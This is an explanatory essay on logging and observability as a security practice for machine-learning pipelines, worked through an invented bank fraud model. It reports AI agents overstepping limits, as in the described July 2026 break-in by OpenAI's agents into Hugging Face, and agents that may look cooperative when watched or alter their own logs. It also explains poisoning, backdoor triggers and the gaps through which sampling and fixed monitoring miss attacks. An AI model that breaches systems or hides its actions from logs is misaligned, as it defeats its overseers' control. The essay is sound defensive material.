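# Observability and logging of machine-learning training and deployment as a security practice

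## Machine-learning tasks, the attacks on them and the records they leave

For security, organisations that train and run machine-learning models record what their training and deployment jobs do, and search the records for attacks, misuse and sabotage, if possible before these cause harm. Most of the tools come from engineers who keep large websites running. The things to protect are newer, and include datasets, training runs and models.

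In machine learning, a program works out its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, as ordinary software does. The product is a model, a file of numbers called weights that turn an input into a prediction. A machine-learning task is any job in making or using a model, from cleaning a dataset to answering a single request. Engineers call organising and running these jobs machine-learning operations, or MLOps. *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine-learning systems, groups the work into four stages: data processing, training, testing and deployment. In practice the work has a few more steps, and the last leads back to the first. An imaginary bank that scores card payments for fraud illustrates the whole cycle.

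### A fraud model and its attackers

The bank begins with several years of card payments. Each record has the amount, merchant, time and country, and a label showing whether the customer later reported fraud. Engineers remove duplicates, deal with missing values and store the result as a training dataset. An attacker who can alter this dataset can carry out data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, but poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) gives the example of a face-recognition system that works properly for legitimate users but also admits anyone wearing a certain pattern. A backdoor in the bank's model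 would let through payments that carry a mark chosen by the attacker.

During training, a program runs through the dataset repeatedly and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. An intruder with access to the job can sabotage it by changing its code, its settings or the weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls it model poisoning when an attacker controls the model's parameters, or when a supplier adds malicious code to a model before the customer receives it. Other intruders want to use the processors rather than tamper with the fraud model. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks across the life cycle, cites the ShadowRay case of September 2023, in which weak authentication let attackers seize computing resources and steal data.

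The bank then evaluates the new model on payments it held back from training, checking how much fraud the model catches and how many honest customers it blocks. A poisoned model may well pass, because a backdoor does nothing on test payments that lack the trigger. A model that passes goes into the registry, a catalogue of model versions. A good registry also records lineage, the chain from data and code through training run and model version to a given prediction. Patel and colleagues describe attackers altering the registry so that staff approve a compromised model for release. A thief can also copy the model's weights from the registry. Gunter Ollmann, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Why Cybersecurity is Critical in MLOps*, points out that a financial model built on decades of transactions may take up only tens of kilobytes, which makes it easier to steal than the data behind it.

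Once deployed, the model sits behind an interface. The payment system sends in a transaction and gets back a score. Anyone who can send transactions can now attack without touching the bank's computers:

- Evasion is the use of deceptive inputs, altered slightly so that the model misjudges them. For the bank, that is a fraudulent payment dressed up to score as an honest one.
- Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by querying it many times and training on the answers. The name is distillation when one language model learns from another's output, and Patel and colleagues mention the allegation that DeepSeek built its V3 model partly in this way from OpenAI's.
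- Membership inference is working out from the model's answers whether a particular person's records were in the training data.
- A flood of requests can slow the service or run up its costs.

Attackers can use stolen credentials at any stage. With a valid password or access token, they can read the dataset, change a training job or download the weights, and the logs will attribute these actions to an employee. Patel and colleagues cite research by IBM's X-Force team on Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI, showing that someone with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models. NIST leaves conventional attacks like these to other classifications. The wider list, which includes them, is more useful to a bank deciding what to log, because an intruder may need stolen credentials before they can start poisoning data.

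Finally, as fraudsters change their habits and the model's scores become less accurate, an automatic rule or the bank's engineers start a new training run on recent payments. The live system therefore supplies training data for the next model, so an attacker who can influence current payments has some influence over that model.

A language-model agent goes through the same cycle. The fraud model returns one score for each request, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) describes agents as taking many steps for each request and using tools such as databases and web services. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A model in training or under test can also act out of bounds without any outside attacker, for instance by using credentials it came across or reaching computers its operators never meant it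 to touch. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In such a case the suspicious activity comes from a job that the operator started, on an account that the operator issued.

### Why these failures are silent

When a bank's fraud model breaks, it still returns a number between 0 and 1, on time and in the right format. The bank may learn that the number was wrong only weeks later, when a customer disputes a charge, whereas customers see error messages within seconds if the payment server breaks. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that a compromised model can make "millions of incorrect decisions while appearing to function normally".

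Mistakes behave in the same way, and there is better first-hand testimony about them. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 European practitioners who had put models into production. One recalled a team that deliberately kept its development decisions from the operations staff to save time on coordination. Someone then changed a database query that supplied the model with data. Nothing crashed, and the practitioner said the error could have cost "close to millions of euros". The team added automatic alerts afterwards. This is one person's memory of an accident, but the pipeline would also have kept running if an intruder had made the same change.

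Shome and colleagues also explain why nobody was looking. Data scientists usually build a first version in a notebook, a document in which they run code piece by piece and check each result before going on. An automated pipeline removes this human check, so the team has to build substitutes such as logs, data checks and alerts.

Even an organisation that notices a change may misread it. Drift is a change over time in the statistics of a model's inputs or outputs, whatever the cause. For example, shopping habits change in December, which shifts the model's scores. An attack that slowly degrades the model can look like this seasonal drift.

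### Metrics, logs, traces, alerts and SIEM

Telemetry is all the data a running system emits about itself. *Signals*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source toolkit OpenTelemetry, lists metrics, logs and traces among the main types of telemetry. Alerts and SIEM (security information and event management) are ways of using telemetry. The records below are invented, but a real fraud-detection system could produce each of them.

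| Term | Meaning | Example from the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A number measured repeatedly over time | 14:05, payments blocked in the last five minutes: 0.9% |
| Log | A time-stamped record of single events | 14:05:12, payment 83121, model version 14, score 0.07, approved |
| Trace | The linked records of one job or request as it passes through several components | Payment 83121: gateway 3 ms, customer history 11 ms, model 6 ms, decision rule 1 ms |
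| Alert | A notification telling a person that something needs attention | 14:20, to the engineer on call: payments blocked under 0.3% for 15 minutes, usual range 0.7% to 1.1% |
| SIEM | A system that gathers logs from many sources and searches them for signs of attack | Match found: an analyst's account logged in from a new country at 02:10 and copied model version 14 at 02:16 |

The metric shows that something has changed across thousands of payments, but an engineer needs the log to identify which ones. The trace shows where in the chain a request went wrong, for example whether the customer history arrived empty before the model ran.

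An alert's value depends on how its reader responds. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how Google's reliability engineers work, defines an alert as a notification for a human, sent by pager, email or ticket. One of the practitioners Shome and colleagues interviewed had an alert much like the bank's. It fired when the system automatically approved fewer claims, which the team took as a possible sign of rising fraud, although a fault in the incoming data could cause the same drop.

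The last row of the table depends on two logs, one of logins and one from the model registry, and neither entry is alarming alone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) defines a SIEM as a system that "collects, centralises, and analyses log data" for cyber security. It can therefore connect the two entries, but only if the bank sends it the registry's log, which does not happen automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that conventional security monitoring covers network traffic, system logs and user behaviour, and that the tools do not assess drift or prediction quality.

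### From operations engineering to security advice

The practice grew out of a conflict in software companies between developers, who wanted to release changes often, and operators, who wanted systems to stay stable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, credit Patrick Debois with starting DevOps in 2008 to join the two groups, and measurement was one of its core principles. In Google's chapter, engineers monitor a service to learn that it has broken or is "about to break", and a typical early warning is a forecast that a database will fill its disk in four hours. The chapter mentions that such data also helps in analysing security breaches but does not pursue the subject. It advises against alerts that fire merely because something looks odd, except in narrow security audits, although security teams often have little other evidence to work from.

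MLOps, which Patel and colleagues date to around 2015, then applied these habits to models, still for engineering reasons. SE-ML's *Build an ML Observability Infrastructure*, an entry in a catalogue of 57 engineering practices, recommends such infrastructure for diagnosing degraded models and satisfying audits.

Security advice came last, and at first it had little evidence behind it. In *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) searched for all usable guidance on securing these pipelines and found 13 sources, only one of them academic. Nine recommended monitoring models and pipelines with metrics and logs, and four recommended anomaly detection and alerts. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has since made "Monitor the system's behaviour" the twelfth of 13 principles in its specification *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for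 AI Models and Systems* (2025), and in December 2025 it issued a full European standard under the same title. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also recommends regularly monitoring and auditing interactions with a live model.

### The promise of early warning

One of the 13 sources, *MLOps Security Best practices*, published by the security company Trend Micro in 2023, has a short section headed "Observability and logging of ML tasks". There Trend Micro claims that observability prevents failures by "providing alerts before an incident occurs", and tells readers to collect access, prediction and model logs, but does not define them. In the bank, an access log would naturally show who read the dataset or copied the weights, and a prediction log would hold each score with its input and model version. A model log would presumably cover the model's history, such as training runs and version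 changes.

Ollmann's article of the same year makes the promise in nearly the same words and calls such alerts "observability". Engineers use that word more broadly, for the degree to which a system's internal state can be worked out from its telemetry. Ollmann was chief technology officer of Devo Technology, which sells logging and security analytics. Neither article gives an example of an alert that came before an attack did damage, or measures how often that happens.

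General guidance on security logs is more modest. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a NIST draft (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), says that continuous log analysis helps to identify incidents "shortly after they have occurred". In its passage on data storage, Trend Micro claims that monitoring logs prevents intrusions and that audit trails help investigators to reconstruct a breach.

The claim to test is that people can use records of machine-learning tasks to detect attacks early enough to prevent harm, as well as to explain it afterwards. Operators can predict when a disk will fill by measuring how fast it is filling, but they cannot predict an attack this way. For the bank's records to help prevent a loss, an attack has to leave a trace in them before the loss occurs, and somebody has to distinguish that trace from ordinary change and act in time. The chance of this varies greatly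 between attacks. Poisoned payments may sit in the dataset for weeks before a model trained on them makes its first bad decision. An attacker can copy a weights file of a few kilobytes in less than a second, and already has the weights by the time the entry appears in the access log.

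## What observability means and how it differs from monitoring

Software engineers borrowed the term "observability" from control theory, the mathematics of controlling systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced it in 1960. In control theory the term has an exact meaning, and a short calculation determines whether a given system is observable.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes a system by its state and its outputs. The state is the least information about the past needed to predict how the past will affect the future. An output is any quantity that an observer can read directly. Engineers can rarely read the whole state, and different states can give the same reading, so Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, calls outputs "many-to-one functions of the state". A system is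 observable if a series of readings is still enough to work out the state. In such a system, according to the engineering institute IEEE, no information about the state is "permanently hidden from an external observer".

Under Kalman's formal definition, a system is completely observable unless its state, perhaps after a change of coordinates, contains a part that affects neither the outputs nor the rest of the state. Changes in such a part cannot be detected from the outputs.

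### The rank test on a poisoned dataset

Suppose an attacker adds the same number of poisoned records to the bank's training dataset every night. The state consists of a, the number of poisoned records so far, and b, the number added each night. Each night, a grows by b and b stays the same. The matrix F, with rows [1, 1] and [0, 1], represents this rule. The measurement matrix H is [1, 0] if the bank has a meter that reads a, and [0, 1] if the meter reads b.

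The first reading equals H times the starting state, the second equals HF times it, the third equals HF² times it, and so on. Kalman's test stacks these multipliers as rows until there is one for each number in the state, so here it stacks H and HF. The system is observable if and only if the rank of the stack, which is the number of independent rows, equals the number of unknowns. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* explains that more readings would not help, because every later row is a combination of rows already in the stack.

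| The meter reads | Rows | Rank | Readings if a = 400 and b = 50 | What the bank can work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | [1, 0] and [1, 1] | 2 | 400, 450, 500 | a = 400, and b = 450 − 400 = 50 |
| b | [0, 1] and [0, 1] | 1 | 50, 50, 50 | b = 50, but a could be any number |

If the bank measures only b, it cannot work out a, however well it analyses the readings. A dataset that started with no poisoned records and one that started with 40,000 will always give the same readings, because a affects neither b nor the meter. If the bank measures a instead, it can also work out b, because b changes a every night.

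A bank would more likely count all records, honest and poisoned together, because it has no meter for poisoned records alone. Suppose 1,000 honest records arrive each night along with the 50 poisoned ones. The state now has four numbers (two totals and two nightly additions), but the count of all records gives a rank of only 2. The bank sees its dataset grow by 1,050 records a night and cannot tell whether 50 of them are poisoned or none are.

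A component whose behavior does not show in a system's output can still cause damage. Kalman describes a simulation on an analogue computer in which one component is unstable but does not affect the output. Small disturbances in that component grow unnoticed until the machine leaves its working range and stops. Kalman also showed that engineers can lose observability by reading the outputs only at intervals. For example, someone who reads a meter once an hour may see no change in a process that repeats every hour.

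Kalman's 1968 lectures distinguish observability from constructibility. Observability in the strict sense means working out an earlier state from the readings that followed it, while constructibility means working out the present state from the readings so far. People who read logs face both tasks. In the example, the bank can do both or neither, because anyone who knows tonight's a and b can calculate last night's. But when a step destroys information, it may be possible to work out the present state and not the earlier one. If the bank wipes its dataset every night and rebuilds it from a trusted copy, engineers know that today's version is clean, but they may be unable to find out what a model trained on yesterday.

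### What software engineers kept

Little of the mathematics carries over to software, because Kalman assumes that F and H are known exactly, and nobody has such an exact description of a payment system with a model inside it. A book from the publisher Packt reports that Bryan Cantrill, co-creator of the diagnostic tool DTrace, argued in 2018 that software is never observable by control theory's yes-or-no measure because it is too complex for anyone to know its complete internal state. The book therefore treats observability as a matter of degree. A system is more observable the more questions people can ask and answer about it.

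The surviving idea is that a system's outputs limit which questions anyone can answer about it. Charity Majors, a co-founder of Honeycomb, which sells observability tools, did much to spread this idea. Honeycomb's *Observability* (2017) contrasts known unknowns, the problems engineers expect and write checks for, with unknown unknowns, such as users complaining while every dashboard is green. In *Closing the Loop on Chaos with Observability*, Majors (2018) described monitoring as one piece of software watching another and added, "You have to tell it what to check for."

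OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines observability's aim as letting people ask questions about a system "without knowing its inner workings". By its standard, a program emits enough telemetry when developers can investigate a problem without adding more. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the opening chapter of a 2022 book by Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda, sets much the same test, requiring that engineers be able to explain a state they have never seen without releasing new code. This condition matters even more for attacks than for bugs. Engineers can add logging and wait for a bug to recur, as it usually does, but logging added after a theft is over can't record how it happened.

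Google's reliability engineers define monitoring as "collecting, processing, aggregating, and displaying real-time quantitative data about a system". DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, from a research programme on software delivery, distinguishes monitoring, which is based on "predefined sets of metrics or logs", from observability, which is based on exploring "properties and patterns not defined in advance".

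To answer an unforeseen question, an investigator needs records of single events. Suppose the bank's model scores 10,000 payments in five minutes and blocks 90 of them. A metric that stores only the block rate, 0.9%, doesn't show whether the 90 payments went to 90 merchants or to one. Sridharan (2018), in *Distributed Systems Observability*, a short book for software developers, warns that evidence can't be extrapolated from averages, percentiles and other data collected mainly for monitoring. Majors, in the charity.wtf post *From Cloudwashing to O11ywashing* (2025) and an earlier post, distinguishes observability from monitoring by when the data is aggregated. A metrics system aggregates events before storing them, so engineers have to choose their questions first, whereas a system that keeps the raw events can aggregate them in any way later.

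Events must also share identifiers so that they can be joined. A log entry for payment 83121 is of limited use if the customer-history service logged its part of the work under a different number. OpenTelemetry similarly says that logs usually lack context and become far more useful when each entry belongs to a trace. A company can therefore have plenty of telemetry and still be able to answer few questions about its systems. Sridharan states that having logs, metrics and traces does not make a system observable.

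### A three-point fall in accuracy

Suppose analysts at the bank check the model's classifications of 2,000 payments each week, half of them fraudulent. Accuracy has been steady at 95%, but in the second week of December it falls to 92%. That is 60 more mistakes than usual, too many to attribute to chance. A monitoring rule compares accuracy with its usual range and alerts the team.

The team knows that something is wrong. Christmas shopping may have changed the payments, a data feed may have broken, or somebody may have poisoned the data behind the newest model, version 14. The weekly figure fits all three explanations equally well. If the bank kept nothing else, the team could not identify the cause, just as the meter reading b did not reveal a. If it also kept each payment's inputs, score and model version, an investigator could look at the mistakes one by one and run the same payments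 through version 13.

| Explanation | Which payments the model gets wrong | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday season | Gifts and travel, across many merchants | Version 13 does worse on them too, and last December's records contain a similar shift |
| Broken feed | Payments that arrived with an empty customer history, all since 09:40 on Tuesday | Both versions score them correctly after engineers fill in the missing history |
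| Poisoned data | Payments with one unusual merchant code, all since version 14 went live | Version 13 scores them correctly, and lineage leads from version 14 to a batch of wrongly labelled records that one account uploaded |

The investigator did not need to know beforehand that merchant codes would matter, as long as the record included the code and an identifier linking the payment to the model and the model to its training data.

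Even very good records may not fully explain a problem. The wrongly labelled batch could be the work of an attacker, or of an employee who misunderstood the labelling instructions. Login records might help to decide between the two, but no log records the employee's intention. More than one cause may also be at work in the same week. Observability helps people investigate once they have started to look, and in this case they started only because monitoring showed a fall in accuracy, which a well-made backdoor need not cause.

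Monitoring and observability sometimes coincide. Suppose the broken feed had happened before, and the bank already had an alert for when more than 1% of payments arrived with an empty customer history. The alert would report both the fault and its cause, so no one would need to investigate. An investigator would have first run that query during the earlier failure, found the answer useful and set it to run every five minutes. The query and the data would be the same as in that investigation, but someone would now have thought of the question in advance.

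### Is observability only a new name?

Many engineers think the distinction is marketing. Honeycomb's article opens with their joke that "we changed the word because developers don't like monitoring." The term's history partly supports them. On a panel at the online conference Conf42 in 2024, Majors recalled "looking for a word that was not monitoring" and finding "observability" on Wikipedia. Honeycomb also liked the word's association with large companies such as Netflix and Twitter, whose engineers already used it internally. In a Google podcast, Fong-Jones complained that people had simply relabeled application performance monitoring, an older kind of product, as observability.

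Google uses "monitoring" so broadly that the term "observability" can look unnecessary. *Monitoring*, a chapter from Google's later workbook, counts structured event logs and traces as types of monitoring data. The earlier chapter says a monitoring system should answer both "what's broken, and why?", and it lists debugging after the event as a use of monitoring. Under this definition, the whole December investigation could be called monitoring.

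The advocates have not agreed on a definition either. Sridharan calls observability a superset of monitoring. Honeycomb concedes that it could be called a subset, and that the tools overlap a great deal, but wants a separate word for the older style of thresholds and fixed dashboards. Majors (2024), in *Is It Already Time To Version Observability?*, declared the definition "debated to death" and settled for calling observability a property of complex systems, like reliability. A year later, Majors's blog called the word "a meaningless term" with a billion-dollar market and blamed rival vendors for selling monitoring under its name. Commercial interests are present throughout the debate. The O'Reilly chapter states that its authors are vendors, and Sridharan's book came out of a collaboration between its publisher and Humio, a log-management software company, although it carries a statement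 of editorial independence.

The sceptics are right about the word "observability", and a buyer should not take it as evidence of anything. Their case is weaker when they deny that observability lets people do things that monitoring doesn't. Nobody can reconstruct what happened to payment 83121 if the bank stored only a five-minute average instead of every score. A buyer can test for this difference by picking a question that nobody prepared for, such as which accounts opened a certain training file in March and which models later used it, and trying to answer it without writing new code.

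### Whether monitoring is enough against attackers

Most faults in a payment service take familiar forms, such as slow responses, error messages and full disks, so engineers can list them and set a threshold for each. Security requires going further than this kind of monitoring because an attacker has every reason to choose a failure that is not on the list. For example, the bank's alert for an unusually low share of blocked payments would be unlikely to catch criminals who used a backdoor for 20 payments a day out of nearly three million, because the share would hardly change.

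Majors and Sridharan based their case for observability on bugs, so applying it to attackers is an analogy. Neither gives figures for how many attacks monitoring misses.

A strong objection is that most intruders use familiar methods. They exploit stolen passwords, unpatched software and badly protected services, and security teams have been writing rules to detect these for many years. The attacks on machine-learning systems described so far fit this pattern, since the ShadowRay attackers exploited weak authentication and IBM's researchers used valid credentials. A fixed rule can catch an account that logs in from a new country and copies a model six minutes later. It also runs continuously, whereas an exploratory search happens only when someone thinks to run it. To detect familiar intrusions, a bank with little money should write the rules first.

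The objection is no longer persuasive once a rule has fired. The security team then has to find out what else the account opened, whether it changed any training data, which models used that data and whether those models are live. The rule's author could not have listed these questions in advance, because they depend on what this particular intruder did. The bank needs the answers to decide whether to reset one password or withdraw a model from service. People still have to interpret the records and act on them. Sridharan points out that interpreting them takes careful thought and a good understanding of the system, and in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, there were warnings on both sides that nobody acted on in time.

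Keeping enough detail for such questions conflicts with the usual engineering practice of limiting what is collected. Google suggests considering the removal of signals that feed no dashboard or alert. This is sensible for keeping a website running, but a security team could lose an access log that it opens only once in three years. Honeycomb instead recommends gathering as much context as possible, and accepts that the volume requires heavy sampling, because one request can generate 50 to 100 events.

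Sampling works well for diagnosing slow web pages, which leave thousands of similar records, but it is likely to miss a single theft. If the bank keeps one event in a hundred at random, it has a 1% chance of keeping the entry for one copied weights file. If criminals use a backdoor on 20 payments, and each leaves one event, the bank has about an 18% chance of keeping at least one of those events. The bank can exempt certain events from sampling, but then somebody has to decide in advance which events matter, which is also the weakness of monitoring.

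### When the system hides its state

Control theory assumes that nobody inside a system is choosing what its instruments show. In Kalman's equations, the outputs depend on the state in a fixed way, though there may be noise. Security teams cannot make the same assumption, because an intruder can choose actions that leave few records, or records identical to those of an employee's normal work. An intruder who gains control of the logging can also change the records.

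The rank test does not detect this. If an attacker alters the bank's meter for poisoned records so that it reads zero every night, the matrices are unchanged and the rank is still 2, so the bank calculates that a = 0 and b = 0. The answer is false, even though the method is sound, because H no longer describes the meter. A language-model agent that can write to its own logs is in the same position as an outside attacker.

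A measurement that the attacker does not control can recover some of the lost information. In the example, the payment system sends 1,000 records to the training dataset each night and keeps its own log of the transfer. The storage system separately counts 1,050 new records. Comparing the two counts reveals that 50 records did not come from the payment system, regardless of what the altered meter shows, although it does not identify which records are poisoned.

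## What to record during training and deployment

Engineers have to choose what to log before they know what an investigator will ask. They can still choose well, because most investigations have to establish who did something, which code and data they used, and what resulted. The source of each field also matters, so a training program should not be the only source of information about its own run. In the last example, the count that exposed 50 extra records came from the storage system, not the altered meter.

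### Training runs

The record below is for run 2291, the invented training run that produced version 14 of the bank's fraud model. Several fields contain hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one byte almost certainly gives a different one.

| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Account ml-17, 28 November, 01:00 | Job scheduler |
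| Code version | 7be1 in the bank's code repository | Job scheduler |
| Configuration | Settings file with hash 03fa | Job scheduler |
| Software environment | System image 88d2, which fixes the version of every library | Job scheduler |
| Data | 36 files, each with its own hash | Storage system |
| Loss | 0.212 at step 40,000 | Training program |
| Gradient norm | 1.8 at step 40,000 | Training program |
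| Hardware use | Four processors, 91% busy for 6 hours | Host machine |
| Network connections | Storage system and model registry only | Network equipment |
| Checkpoints | 20 written by the job, one read by account ml-17 | Storage system |
| Result | Weights with hash 9c41, registered as version 14 | Model registry |

Engineers who have the code version, configuration, environment and data can repeat a training run and check whether they get a similar model. The record has a hash for each data file, because a single hash for the whole dataset would show that something had changed but not where. The storage system should calculate these hashes when the job reads the files. If an engineer calculates them earlier, somebody can alter a file before the job reads it, and the record will describe data that the job never used.

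The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a gradient with entries 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. The norm measures how strongly the current batch of data pushes the weights to change. An unusual batch can raise the norm sharply while the average loss barely changes, which is a reason to log both.

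A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a training job saves partway through so that it can resume after a crash. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, and an altered checkpoint affects everything the job does after resuming from it. The log therefore needs to record both reads and writes of checkpoints, with the account responsible for each. Network connections are easier to interpret, because a training job normally contacts only a few known machines.

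These records are small. Loss and gradient norm, at 8 bytes each, take up 1.6 MB over 100,000 steps, so the bank does not need to record less to save space. Many teams already collect some of these records for other reasons. Three of the practitioners Shome and colleagues interviewed used experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases, which automatically log performance metrics and loss curves so that data scientists can compare runs. A security team also needs the network and checkpoint records, which usually belong to a different department.

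### Requests to a deployed model

The bank's log entry for payment 83121 already has the time, the model version, the score of 0.07 and the decision. It also needs the account that sent the request, the inputs and the response time. The decision rule needs its own version number, since someone could let fraud through by changing the threshold for blocking a payment without changing the model.

For a language model, the record should also include the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the request and in the answer. These counts show how much text an account has obtained, even if the operator keeps none of it.

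The bank should save the inputs as the model received them. If it saved only the payment number and looked up the rest later, it might find a complete customer history, even though the history was empty when it reached the model at 14:05. An investigator who reran the payment with the complete history would get a different score and might wrongly blame the model.

Some operators cannot keep inputs and outputs at all. One of Shome and colleagues' interviewees, who handled sensitive client data, considered it "fundamental that we don't store any information", and the team relied on weaker signals such as user feedback. Storing hashes is a compromise that lets an investigator who already has a suspicious input check whether anyone submitted exactly that input before. Hashes don't help find similar inputs, because a payment of €50.01 has a completely different hash from one of €50.00. Nor can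 hashes be used to learn about an attack whose inputs the investigator has never seen.

### Agents

An agent's final answer is poor evidence of what the agent did. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, point out that a correct answer can conceal an unsafe action on the way to it. The log therefore needs an entry for every step. Suppose the bank has an agent that handles disputed charges. Each of its tool calls should leave a record of:

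- the task, the step number, the agent's identity and the credential it used
- the tool and its arguments, for example a payment search for customer 40871 over the last 90 days
- the result, for example 12 payments, or an error or refusal
- any reasoning that the model wrote before the call.

If the log omits a call's arguments, a search for one customer's payments looks the same as a search for every customer's. The log should also include refused requests, because an agent that tries six locked databases has done something worth knowing about, even if it obtained nothing.

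Recorded reasoning needs more caution than the other fields. It may show an investigator why the agent called a tool, but the model generated that text, and it may not be what caused the action. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), cites research in which monitoring such reasoning showed "promising early signs", as well as warnings that a model may appear cooperative when it is under observation. The tool's own log is better evidence of what happened. If the payment database recorded 14 searches and the agent's log contains only 12, the bank needs to investigate the two missing searches.

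### From one wrong payment to an uploader

If a customer reports payment 83121 as fraud, the bank will want to know why the model gave it such a low score and whether anyone caused this deliberately. Answering these questions requires five sets of records, which different systems keep. An investigator can connect them only where one record shares an identifier with the next.

| Record | Link it provides | If the link is missing |
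|---|---|---|
| Prediction log | Payment 83121 to model version 14 | Nobody knows for certain which model gave the score |
| Model registry | Version 14 to training run 2291 | The weights have no known origin |
| Training record | Run 2291 to 36 data files, by hash | The team may know the files' names but not what they contained |
| Cleaning-job record | Cleaned file 5d20 to uploaded file e07b | The trail ends at an automatic job |
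| Upload log | File e07b to account an-36, 27 November, 02:31 | Nobody knows who supplied the records |

The first three links lead to 36 files but don't identify which one caused the mistake. The payment has an unusual merchant code, so the investigator searches the files for it. Only file 5d20 contains the code, in 300 fraudulent payments labeled "honest". The bank removes duplicates before training, so 5d20 has a different hash from the uploaded file. The record of the cleaning job connects the two files because it lists the hashes of the job's input and output.

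This is good evidence but not yet proof. Engineers can test it by training another model from the same code, configuration and data, but without the 300 records. If the new model gives payment 83121 a high score, the records very probably caused the mistake. Even then, somebody other than the owner of account an-36 may have uploaded them using a stolen password.

The investigator can also follow the links in the other direction, from file e07b to every training run that used it, every model version those runs produced, and every payment with the same merchant code that those versions approved. This gives the bank a list of customers to contact and models to withdraw.

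An investigator can sometimes make up for a missing identifier. If the prediction log has no model version but only one version was live at 14:05, the time is enough to identify it. But companies often run two versions side by side to compare them, as one of Shome and colleagues' interviewees did. The investigator can then run the inputs through both versions and see which returns 0.07, provided the bank kept the inputs and both models, and the two scores differ.

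A missing data hash does more damage. Suppose the training record has only the file name, payments_november, and the bank has since replaced the file with a corrected version. The link still appears to work, but it leads to clean data, so an investigator would wrongly conclude that poisoning had not occurred. A shared account causes a similar problem at the last step. If all uploads go through an account named data-service, every log entry names that account but does not show which person uploaded the file.

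There are two ways to create these identifiers. The first component to handle a request assigns it a number, which every later component has to pass on. If one drops the number, later records can't be linked to the request. For a file, the identifier can be a hash, which different departments can calculate independently and get the same result. But any change to the file, even a harmless change of format, produces a new hash, so somebody has to record the conversion.

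### Storage and sampling

A service that answers 10 million requests a day and writes a 4 KB record for each produces 40 GB a day, or about 7.3 TB in six months. The bank, with nearly three million payments a day, would need about 2.1 TB over the same period. Either amount fits on a single large hard drive. If the service runs agents and each request leads to 50 steps with a 4 KB record each, the same 10 million requests produce 2 TB a day, or 365 TB in six months.

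Besides buying the hard drive, the company has to pay to copy the records, protect them and make them searchable. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, who reported that logs and metrics strained resources, especially storage.

Operators usually save space by keeping a random sample of records. If an operator keeps each record with probability p, and an attack leaves k records, the chance of keeping at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the earlier example of 20 backdoor payments, the bank would have to keep about 14% of all records to have a 95% chance of keeping at least one of the 20. It would then keep only about three of them on average, which may be too few for anyone to notice that they share a merchant code.

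Sampling can also break the links between records. If four components each independently keep one record in ten, all four records of a request survive with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Of 10 million requests a day, only about 1,000 would keep a complete chain of records. Components can avoid this by sampling on the shared request number, for example by keeping every request whose hashed number ends in 0. They then all keep the same requests, which leaves about a million complete chains a day.

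Many operators keep logs of all errors and slow requests but only a sample of the rest. This helps them find faults, but a payment that goes through because of a backdoor is quick and causes no error, so its log may be discarded.

It is better for security to keep a short record of every request and the full content of only a few. At 200 bytes each, 10 million short records a day add up to 365 GB in six months, and full records for 1% of requests add 73 GB. The total is 6% of the original 7.3 TB. The short records include each request's time, account, model version and result, so an investigator can still count and join the requests. The operator can no longer search the content of the other 99%. This would suit the bank poorly, since it would lose most of the merchant codes to save less than 2 TB. It makes more sense for an operator whose agents produce 2 TB of records a day.

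### What teams record in practice

In the 2025 survey, 77% of the 91 practitioners said they monitored their production systems. Only 47% used automated monitoring, while 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on feedback from users. The share of models that are monitored is probably lower than 77%, because a practitioner who monitors one of five models would answer yes. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most production models had no monitoring.

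*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what teams record. It draws on seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The researchers asked each group to describe real incidents and how its members had investigated them, without suggesting what information a team should keep.

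The groups were most likely to keep records near the model's output. Six of the seven tracked statistics of the predictions, such as the share of positive results, and five tracked statistics of the inputs at prediction time. Only two had graphs showing how data passed from its source through each transformation to the model. In the bank's example, such a graph would show the link between files 5d20 and e07b. One group without one needed "a pretty busy two weeks" to trace a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the system that took in the data.

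That group worked in financial technology and was the only one the researchers rated as advanced. It recorded versions and configurations, but one member said of the version that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it". An alert about a sudden change in the data therefore didn't include the configuration change that had come just before. Leest and colleagues conclude that teams usually have this history but keep it separate from their alerts. A security team would have the same problem and less time to solve it.

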